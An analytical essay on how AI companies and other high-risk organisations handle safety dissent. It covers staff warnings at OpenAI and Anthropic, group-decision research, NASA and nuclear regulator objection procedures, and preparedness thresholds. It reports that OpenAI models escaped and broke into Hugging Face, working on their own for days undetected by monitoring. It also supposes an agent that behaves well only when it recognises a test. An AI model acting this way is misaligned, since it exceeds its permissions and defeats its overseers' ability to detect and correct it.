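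More specific evidence came in September, when The New York Times reported that executives had answered the two employees' security warnings by saying that tests needed to move quickly. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the article's opening. The employees had written that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to assess their capabilities or to keep them secure. The executives wanted to release the models on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, blames greed.

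The executives reportedly replied that the schedule was the issue and didn't argue that the employees had misjudged the danger. The two employees seem to have agreed with each other. If that is accurate, the executives didn't need a divided safety team to put the deadline first. But they may have said more than the employees passed on, or they may have had a milder threat model. Mowshowitz complains that even after the break-in, OpenAI thought its problem was "mostly prosaic", and someone who expects only ordinary security faults will see less reason to miss a launch date.

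A Chinese-language summary of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), reports that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and Altman wasn't closely involved. A president who is also responsible for releasing products would feel the effects of a delay more directly than those of a rare accident.

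OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism, admitting in its report on the break-in that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, as Axios noted. According to an update from The Next Web, OpenAI rejects other parts, such as the Financial Times' report that it had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team to streamline before a stock market listing.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson called the staff smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. In the essay, Robinson recommends the methods of nuclear power stations, which plan slowly and use several layers of backup so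 that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

Robinson's argument also concerns iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay's claim that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. If OpenAI learned enough from its failures to make them half as common each year, but the average failure became three times as damaging each year, the expected harm would still rise by 50% a year. Iterative deployment therefore works only while the safeguards improve faster than the damage from each failure grows.

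A dispute over iterative deployment could be a real disagreement about threat models. Someone who expects failures to stay small can sincerely defend it as the quickest way to learn, while someone who thinks one failure could be catastrophic can't accept it. Iterative deployment also brings in revenue sooner, so its supporters have little reason to look for flaws in it.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply addresses past failures better than Robinson's claim that the approach will keep producing new ones.

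Robinson isn't a programmer, and came to OpenAI in 2023 doubtful of both the most optimistic and the most alarming claims about AI. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall finds this background reassuring, though he suspects that three years at the company left Robinson with some of its assumptions. Marshall thinks the policy answer is much the same whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the companies are merely careless. That may be true for a regulator, but the distinction matters more inside a company, because careless staff need better procedures, while people who disagree about the danger may follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions.

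### When the people giving warnings agree

Court documents about Meta suggest that managers don't always listen to safety staff even when those staff agree, so division among them may not be the only reason commercial pressure wins. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages from early 2024 that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. The messages were about AI companions that could hold romantic conversations, and who should be allowed to use them.

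Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that offering adults romantic companions that portrayed people under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible, and the company's global safety head agreed. Another employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused and said the decision was that of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, doubted that Meta wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

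None of these people seems to have been distracted by an argument over which danger was worse. But the messages don't show leaders rejecting every warning. One employee reported that Zuckerberg also opposed romantic chatbots that portrayed minors, and wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. According to notes of a meeting, he wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed, and spoke of choice and avoiding censorship. His position could reflect different values, a commercial calculation or both. The documents public at that point included nothing written by Zuckerberg, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. That same month, the company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

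Anthropic is a better test because its staff agree about a much larger danger. Jacob Coxon worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports how Coxon compared the two companies. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are racing to build the technology first. He thought neither company was acting responsibly.

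Two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI companies in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that these companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Tech Brew (2026) had similarly written in February that Anthropic probably spends more time than anyone studying how models could go wrong but pursues the next model just as aggressively.

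If Coxon is right, a company can race without any disagreement about whether AI is dangerous. Both companies are building more powerful models, though only one company's staff take the danger to heart. If Anthropic's senior staff are the most worried people there, they also can't be described as managers who failed to listen to their engineers.

Disagreement may still matter. The comparison depends largely on one person's impression of two large companies. Hubinger and Marks both study misalignment, and a colleague who works on biological weapons risks might have a different threat model. People can also agree that AI might kill everyone and disagree about whether this particular model is dangerous, which is the question a release review has to answer. A team that agrees about the risk of extinction could still lose an argument over a launch date because its members want different controls.

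Disagreement among reviewers can lead to more launches even if most would have gone ahead without it. Suppose a company launches 60% of the time when its reviewers all object and 90% of the time when they are split. Of every 90 launches that go ahead with split reviewers, 60 would have gone ahead even if all the reviewers had objected. Incentives would then account for most of the launches, but getting the reviewers to agree in their objections could still prevent a third of them. Nobody has published figures like these for an AI company. Calculating them would require a list of objections and their outcomes, including the cases where managers listened.

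### The argument for being in front

Anthropic's staff are building a technology they fear. As Coxon describes it, they believe no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. In their view, if somebody is going to build it anyway, the world is better off with a careful company in the lead.

Whether this is right depends partly on how the careful company's participation affects everyone else. Suppose a careless company with no serious competitor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. When a careful company starts competing with it, both have to hurry.

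| Effect of the competition | Risk if the careful company wins | Risk if the careless company wins | Joining lowers the overall risk if the careful company's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurry a little | 12% | 24% | 1 in 3 |
| Both hurry a lot | 16% | 32% | 3 in 4 |

In the first row, a careful company with an even chance of winning would lower the overall risk from 20% to 18%. In the second, the same company would raise it to 24%, even though it would still be twice as safe as its rival. So Anthropic would have to show that it is more careful than other companies and also that it hasn't sped them up much. The second is harder to measure. Anthropic might also do good in ways the table doesn't include, such as publishing safety research that its rivals use or persuading governments to act.

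The argument could be correct, but it is very convenient. Nolan reports that Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. People who stand to become rich if a company keeps building may find its reasons for building more persuasive, much like the mortgage managers who bought houses during the boom. Any company can make the same argument about its rivals, and two companies that both believe it will race each other. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what would prove it wrong, such as evidence that its own releases were making competitors cut their testing.

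Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the plan, according to Constantin. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development, but also argues that more powerful AI will be needed to make its successors safe. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Ten days earlier, it had announced a pause that covered only some kinds of work.

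If these leaders mean what they say, their problem is competition between companies. Each leader may prefer that all companies slow down but fear losing if only their own does, and agreement among one company's reviewers would not remove that fear. The fear is also an incentive, but it differs from a manager's bonus and probably needs a different remedy.

### When staff changed the plan

Employees have sometimes made leaders give up revenue. In 2018 nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and publicly promised not to build AI for weapons.

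The signatories probably had many reasons, from opposing war in general to worrying about software errors, but they all made the same demand, which fits the idea that unity gives objectors power. Google may also have had a commercial incentive to meet that demand, because the contract was small for Google and the engineers were hard to replace. Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025.

A united staff doesn't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees owned equity, and a planned sale of their shares depended on the company staying intact.

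*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the company's politics. The case has less to do with safety than the headline might suggest, because the dispute was about OpenAI's position on AI policy and political activity. It is evidence that employees can make Brockman, the president, back down, but not that they can stop a launch.

The letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026 was closer to a safety decision. It called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response, although the companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models at the time. The signatories could want a slower pace without sharing a threat model, and signing didn't require them to choose one. Their employers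 could accept the general idea without giving up any particular product.

OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, Constantin reports. A company that always put revenue first would have found a reason to release it. The decision came after months of bad publicity, so a reputation for unsafe products may have become a commercial problem. But the failed tests also gave the people who wanted to wait a result as definite as the launch date. The two employees who wrote to executives earlier in the year had no such result.

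## Ways of arguing that improve decisions

*Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled 30 studies and found that teams with more task conflict, meaning disagreement about the content of their work, performed worse. The average correlation was −0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Personal friction had almost the same correlation with performance (−0.22). These results don't support the view, taught in management textbooks by about 2000, that teams benefit from task conflict and suffer only from personal friction.

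*The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found almost no correlation between task conflict and group performance (−0.01). A newer synthesis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covered task conflict in 17,667 teams and found a correlation of −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in team performance.

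The correlation varies widely around that average, though. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings. If those correlations follow a bell curve, about 38% of them are positive, meaning that teams that argue more also do better in those settings.

The clearest pattern across studies is that task conflict has a stronger negative correlation with performance when it accompanies personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart found an average correlation of −0.35 in studies where task conflict and personal friction rose and fell closely together, compared with −0.10 where they were more separate. People who can't tell criticism of their plan from criticism of themselves probably benefit little from either.

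The type of performance matters too. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 with teams' general effectiveness but 0.19 with the quality of their decisions, which is what a safety team cares about. The second figure comes from only eight samples, and the true average could easily be negative. They also found no reliable sign that top management teams are an exception, as the 2012 synthesis had suggested, so a safety committee of senior executives shouldn't assume that its arguments are useful.

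Most of these studies surveyed team members, so cause and effect are hard to tell apart. The correlation was more negative when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time, and close to zero when they measured performance later. This is roughly what we would expect if poor performance makes teams argue more.

### Facts that only one person knows

The experiments most relevant to a safety team involve a hidden profile, a decision where the members together know enough to find the best option but no member does alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in 1985. In a later version, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Each student read six of each candidate's ten characteristics and handed back the sheet before the discussion.

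| Candidate | What each student read | What the three students knew between them |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

All three students had read the same four good points about A, but each had read a different pair of bad ones. C's strengths were divided among them in much the same way. Most students therefore preferred A, B or D at first, and they had to share what they had read to discover that C was much better.

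Groups are bad at pooling what their members know. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when each member had different facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups whose information was split this way, known as a hidden profile, were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

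Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of three people independently has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know will come up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), compared with 50% for a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and some groups compare preferences without discussing the facts.

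People may still choose badly after all the facts have been shared. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, had people read the record of a discussion that included every fact, and hardly any of those whose own information had misled them found the best option. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave group members the same goal and paid them for good choices, but most groups still chose an inferior option. Groups can therefore decide badly even when every member has a good reason to decide well, so incentives may not explain all bad safety decisions.

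People with different threat models can easily create a hidden profile by themselves, because each collects facts about one danger. Suppose that at the company with the AI agent, the misuse reviewer knows that a customer runs the agent from an account shared by dozens of contractors. The misalignment reviewer knows that the agent saves any password it finds, and the theft reviewer knows that one of those contractors also maintains the company's own servers. None of these facts alone would stop a launch, but together they mean that the agent may have saved a password to the servers holding the model's weights where dozens of people can read it.

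### Whether disagreement helps

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make groups share more information, but their experiment didn't support this. The best option was found by 12% of the groups they had tried to divide and 24% of the others. They had tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, which doesn't reliably make people disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked each student for a private preference and then formed groups based on the answers.

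| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all three were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The 26% is the most interesting figure because nobody in those groups started with the right answer. Disagreement seems to have made people look harder. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. One of the groups that agreed chose a candidate without mentioning a single fact. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. This evidence suggests that a reviewer who is wrong about the main danger can still improve the decision by disagreeing.

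This evidence isn't strong. The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, and nearly three-quarters of the groups whose members all disagreed and were all wrong still chose badly.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, only 8 (19%) chose the best candidate, although members were fairly confident that they had. In 16 groups, exactly one member had preferred the best candidate beforehand. Two of those groups chose that candidate, a much smaller share than the students' 62%.

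The students knew that each of them had some unique information, but nobody had told the board members this. That might explain much of the difference, though the board members also had less time. If it does, the chair of a release review could help by saying at the start that everyone knows something the others don't.

### Real dissent and assigned opposition

A team whose members all agree can assign some of them to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the plan. At the AI company, that person would look for faults in the plan to launch. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and then everyone debates the two. The company's rival plan might assume that the agent can tell when it is being tested.

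In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary attempts to reach consensus. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. A company that judges its safety meetings by how people feel afterwards could therefore choose consensus, even though it produced the weakest recommendations.

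Later experiments are less favourable to assigned opposition. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Coffeng and colleagues consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that giving each option its own advocate led people to share more information but not to make better decisions.

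Coffeng and colleagues had some of their board members use the same procedure and gave others a form for listing pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups that used either method found the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. The numbers are too small to show that the methods did harm. But the groups that used them were more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons properly, so a formal procedure can make a review feel more thorough without making it better.

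In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth published in 2001, a person who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than a person playing devil's advocate. Original thinking doesn't guarantee a correct decision, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that dissent's effects on individuals may not carry over to group discussions. There are still good reasons to expect sincere dissent to help groups more. Colleagues can dismiss a devil's advocate's objections as part of the exercise, and the devil's advocate can drop them when the meeting ends. The devil's advocate may also know nothing that the others don't, while a theft reviewer who has spent a month testing the servers certainly does.

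A company that already has real disagreement should therefore use it before assigning anyone to argue the opposing side. It will lose much of the benefit if the dissenter gives in early, like the misalignment reviewer who settled for checking one change in ten. Assigning someone to disagree makes more sense when everyone sincerely agrees, since the groups that agreed on a wrong answer did worst in the pilot experiment.

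### A procedure for the three reviewers

These results suggest a procedure for a release review, although none of the experiments tested all of it together.

1. Each person privately estimates the chance that each threat will cause serious harm in the first year, using a definition of "serious harm" that everyone has agreed on.
2. Each person lists the facts behind their estimates, including facts that point the other way. The chair combines the lists, and the group starts with the facts that only one person knew.
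3. Everyone privately writes a new set of estimates.
4. Each person records what result would change their mind and by how much, and someone agrees to go and get that result.

Private estimates stop people from simply joining the majority. Of the 35 groups of board members in which at least two people started with the same favourite, 29 chose that favourite. In the Delphi method, experts follow much the same sequence of making private estimates, sharing their reasons and revising. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends this method, along with a log of decisions and dates for reviewing them.

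Some evidence also supports the lists. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people were more likely to identify the best option if they listed and organised all the information. The form Coffeng and colleagues gave board members didn't help, perhaps because people filled it in from memory and could include only what someone remembered to say. Reviewers should therefore bring their notes. More generally, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch pooled 72 studies in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* and found that teams that shared more information performed better.

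Suppose the three reviewers follow these steps, starting from the same estimates as before.

| Threat | Misuse reviewer | Misalignment reviewer | Theft reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 12% → 4% | 1% → 2% | 1% → 2% | 4.7% → 2.7% |
| Misalignment | 1% → 2% | 12% → 12% | 1% → 2% | 4.7% → 5.3% |
| Theft | 1% → 9% | 1% → 8% | 12% → 12% | 4.7% → 9.7% |

The misuse reviewer, who had been relying on tests of an old filter, learns that engineers have replaced it. The other two learn from the theft reviewer that a former contractor can still log in to the servers. On the first set of averages, the agent would have met the company's 5% limit for every threat, but it now fails on theft and, narrowly, on misalignment. The company can deal with the theft problem in an afternoon by closing the account.

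The disagreement about misalignment is harder to resolve because nobody has decisive evidence. The misalignment reviewer thinks the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, and the other two disagree. The last step is meant for such disagreements. The misalignment reviewer writes that 200 clean runs in a setting the agent can't distinguish from real use would lower their estimate to 3%. The others write that one clear case of the agent hiding its actions would raise theirs to 15%. The team now knows which test to run, and at least one person has committed to changing their estimate based on the result.

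The procedure could still go wrong because people cling to their first opinion, and writing it down may make them cling harder. Asking for estimates of each threat is therefore probably better than asking for a vote on the launch. Everyone also has to revise, not only the people with the highest estimates, as in Anthropic's February survey. A team shouldn't expect to agree at the end. The worried and sceptical forecasters who exchanged reasons for eight weeks hardly changed their views, though they learned which questions divided them.

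### From short tasks to rare disasters

The students choosing a pilot knew that they could find the right answer together, which seems to matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery after some groups were told that the clues were enough to identify the culprit and others that they weren't. Groups that believed they could solve the case were better at using clues that only one member had. A release team usually has no such assurance. Its members may pool everything they know and still lack the fact that matters, because nobody has run the test that would reveal it.

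Sometimes the fact is available but nobody brings it up. The people arguing the night before Challenger's launch largely left out the flights with undamaged O-rings. A list of all the relevant facts might have helped, if someone had thought to include those flights.

The laboratory tasks also make facts easy to weigh. Every characteristic of a pilot mattered about equally, so students could find the best candidate by counting. In a safety review, one bad fact can outweigh seven good ones, and people with different threat models will disagree about which fact that is. Sharing information can't settle that disagreement, but it at least helps people see that they disagree.

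Another problem is that companies get little feedback on their decisions. An experimenter can tell a group immediately whether it was right, but a company that launches a dangerous system will usually avoid disaster anyway. Suppose a better way of arguing cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% per launch. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 launches with each method to have a good chance of detecting the improvement from disasters alone. Companies will have to judge their procedures by other signs, such as how often a review turns up a fact that most of the people present didn't know.

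Differences in power may be the biggest obstacle. The students were equals, and none could damage another's career. Real teams have bosses, and Yuan and colleagues found that struggles over rank had the strongest negative correlation with performance of any kind of conflict (−0.38, from 15 samples). A form may not be enough to get employees to speak up if they keep quiet around their boss. Everyone in the experiments stood to gain from the right answer, whereas a product manager with a bonus at stake may prefer not to mention an awkward fact.

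Private estimates help a little, because the manager can't influence them by speaking first. But on a team with three specialists, everyone can guess who put the chance of theft at 12%. Someone from outside the team could collect the estimates and pass on only the range and the reasons. The manager would then hear the strongest case for waiting without knowing for certain who made it, and could still decide to launch.

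## Who can stop a project, and on what grounds

A manager who has heard the strongest case for waiting can still launch unless somebody else has the power to say no. After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the investigation board found that the agency's safety staff had little power to stop a launch, partly because the shuttle programme funded them. The board recommended a separate engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

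NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. A programme manager can accept a remaining risk to people's lives only if these authorities formally agree that it is acceptable. The people taking the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent, a choice that Challenger's crew did not have.

NASA's staff also have a formal way to dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a review at a higher level. If they ask for a review, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, the points they dispute and what each recommends, and present it to a more senior manager. The dispute can go as high as NASA's Administrator. The joint account should be especially useful to people with different threat models, because they have to work out what they disagree about before anyone rules on it.

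### A launch over two objections

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery. A large piece of foam had come off the fuel tank on the previous flight. Engineers had since removed the section it came from, but other foam pieces, called ice-frost ramps, could still break off.

The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled Scolese and O'Connor. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue, so the launch mainly put the vehicle and the programme at risk. A delay would also have squeezed the remaining flights into less time. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on the record but didn't appeal, because they agreed that the crew could wait safely on the station. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

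One safe flight is very weak evidence that Griffin was right, since a flight with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster would still end safely 98% of the time. But Griffin knew about the objections and had to answer them, whereas the officials who gave Challenger its final approval never heard about the engineers' concerns. The three also seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about how much risk to an empty shuttle was acceptable. More analysis couldn't have settled that question, so someone with authority had to decide it.

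Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people at NASA, so their example offers little reassurance to a junior engineer. The technical authorities were also in place during Starliner's 2024 flight, when colleagues berated safety engineers and some staff felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe.

### Formal objections at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets any employee who thinks an established agency position is wrong file a differing professional opinion. A panel of colleagues examines it, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. A separate procedure lets staff refuse to endorse a draft document.

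Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, filed one of these opinions in 2013. Geologists had discovered another fault just offshore. Peck argued that it could shake the plant harder than the licence allowed for, and that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed they were safe. The agency replied that engineers had already checked the plant against stronger shaking from a different fault, so the dispute was largely about which standard applied. The agency rejected Peck's opinion in 2014 and later rejected his appeal. The reactors kept running throughout.

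Peck received a written answer through the procedure, but no delay. How often objectors win is a poor measure of whether such a procedure works, because the agency may usually be right, and a manager who knows that staff can file an objection may change a bad decision before anyone files one.

The standard of proof can matter more than the procedure. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that parts on top of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio were cracked and leaking, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by 31 December. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March. The two sides compromised on 16 February. After the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the cooling water.

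The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency seemed to have demanded "absolute proof" of a safety problem, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The inspector general also thought a wish to save the owner money had influenced the shutdown date. The agency's chairman disputed the criticism. Either way, the staff had the legal power to stop the reactor but no agreed standard for using it.

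### Banks with powerful risk officers

Accidents and individual objections can't show what independent authority does on average. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) compared large American banking groups by scoring the power and independence of their risk managers. The score reflected whether a group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was.

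Groups with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share performance during it. Between 1995 and 2010, groups with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

This is the best statistical evidence that a powerful risk officer helps, but cautious banks may simply be more likely to appoint one. Suppose that 10% of 50 cautious banks and 40% of 50 bold ones will suffer a huge loss in a crisis, and that powerful risk officers have no effect. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones appoint one, 16% of the banks with a powerful risk officer will suffer a huge loss, compared with 34% of the banks without one.

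| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Expected huge losses | Share of banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful risk officer | 40 | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| Weak or no risk officer | 10 | 40 | 17 | 34% |

Banks with powerful officers suffer huge losses less than half as often, even though the officers made no difference. The opposite bias is also possible. A bank planning to take large risks may appoint a powerful officer because it needs one, which would make such officers look less useful than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli made statistical adjustments for these problems, but no adjustment can fully account for an attitude that wasn't measured.

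Banks also differ from AI companies in that they can express most of their dangers as possible losses of money. This probably helps their risk officers, because they and the traders at least argue in the same units.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Companies set capability thresholds to try to have the argument about stronger controls before there is a finished model, a launch date or a customer. METR's comparison of company policies lists conditions for halting development as one of their common elements. The companies say they will stop work on a model if it shows a dangerous capability before they have adequate controls for it.

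When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a threshold based on whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore switched on stronger protections, including classifiers to block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

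Under that rule, a worried employee didn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. The protections applied unless colleagues could prove it was harmless. It probably helped that Anthropic could switch the protections on and still release the model.

Triggering a control doesn't guarantee that it runs. The classifiers were missing from one setting for eleven months, starting that same month. After Anthropic discovered the gap, it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

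### An argument over words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as published in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "critical", the highest threshold, even if the company never plans to release the model. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that several outsiders thought the July break-in at Hugging Face met this definition. They included Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog.

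Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The first definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws the models had used were severe enough. The definition might apply only if a model took control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

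The two sides had already had a similar argument in February, when critics said OpenAI had skipped required protections against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the lower "high" level for hacking. OpenAI replied that those protections were required only when hacking ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which the model hadn't demonstrated. Johnson pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked by themselves for days.

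The people in these exchanges disagreed about whether an AI breaking into another company matched the wording of a rule written before it happened. Nobody claimed that the break-in was safe. A vague rule is easy to adopt because people with different threat models can all approve it, but they then have to interpret it when a great deal of money depends on the answer. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who would bear the cost of a halt therefore have most of the say over whether the rule requires one.

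A threshold also works only if the company suspects that a model might be near it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company's new monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Before the break-in, anyone proposing to use that much computing power to monitor a research model would have had to persuade colleagues that the model was more capable than they thought.

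OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model at the time of the break-in. This trigger is better in one respect, because teams can usually agree more easily on whether one model is as capable as another than on whether it could defeat "well-defended" systems.

### OpenAI rewrites its framework

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. Axios reports that OpenAI was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

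On 1 September OpenAI decided that its new model Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has put in that category, so it hadn't put the Hugging Face attackers there. OpenAI had already paused some of the work on Astra in August, before further tests confirmed that the model met the threshold, so doubt was enough to slow the project.

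Rewriting the rules at that moment looks suspicious, because a company can always escape a strict rule by declaring it out of date. But OpenAI made some requirements stricter, and it wrote most of the framework in 2023, when it could hardly have anticipated agents that improvise their own message board. The change would be easier to trust if OpenAI published each old requirement next to its replacement and said which models would have triggered each.

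### From thresholds to overall risk

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to hold back a model that had crossed a threshold until the matching protections were ready. The February 2026 version, which predates the summer's incidents, still has thresholds but relies more on regular reports that assess the overall risk from the company's models.

Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's new policy abandons its promises to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that a company can raise industry standards much more effectively if it is one of the leaders, and that Anthropic has often accepted commercial costs for safety, for instance by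 delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering requests about biology.

There are good technical reasons to assess overall risk. A model just below a threshold may be more dangerous than a well-protected one above it, and thresholds can miss dangers that nobody wrote down. The August 2026 report, for example, could take the summer's unexpected break-ins into account when it raised the misalignment rating.

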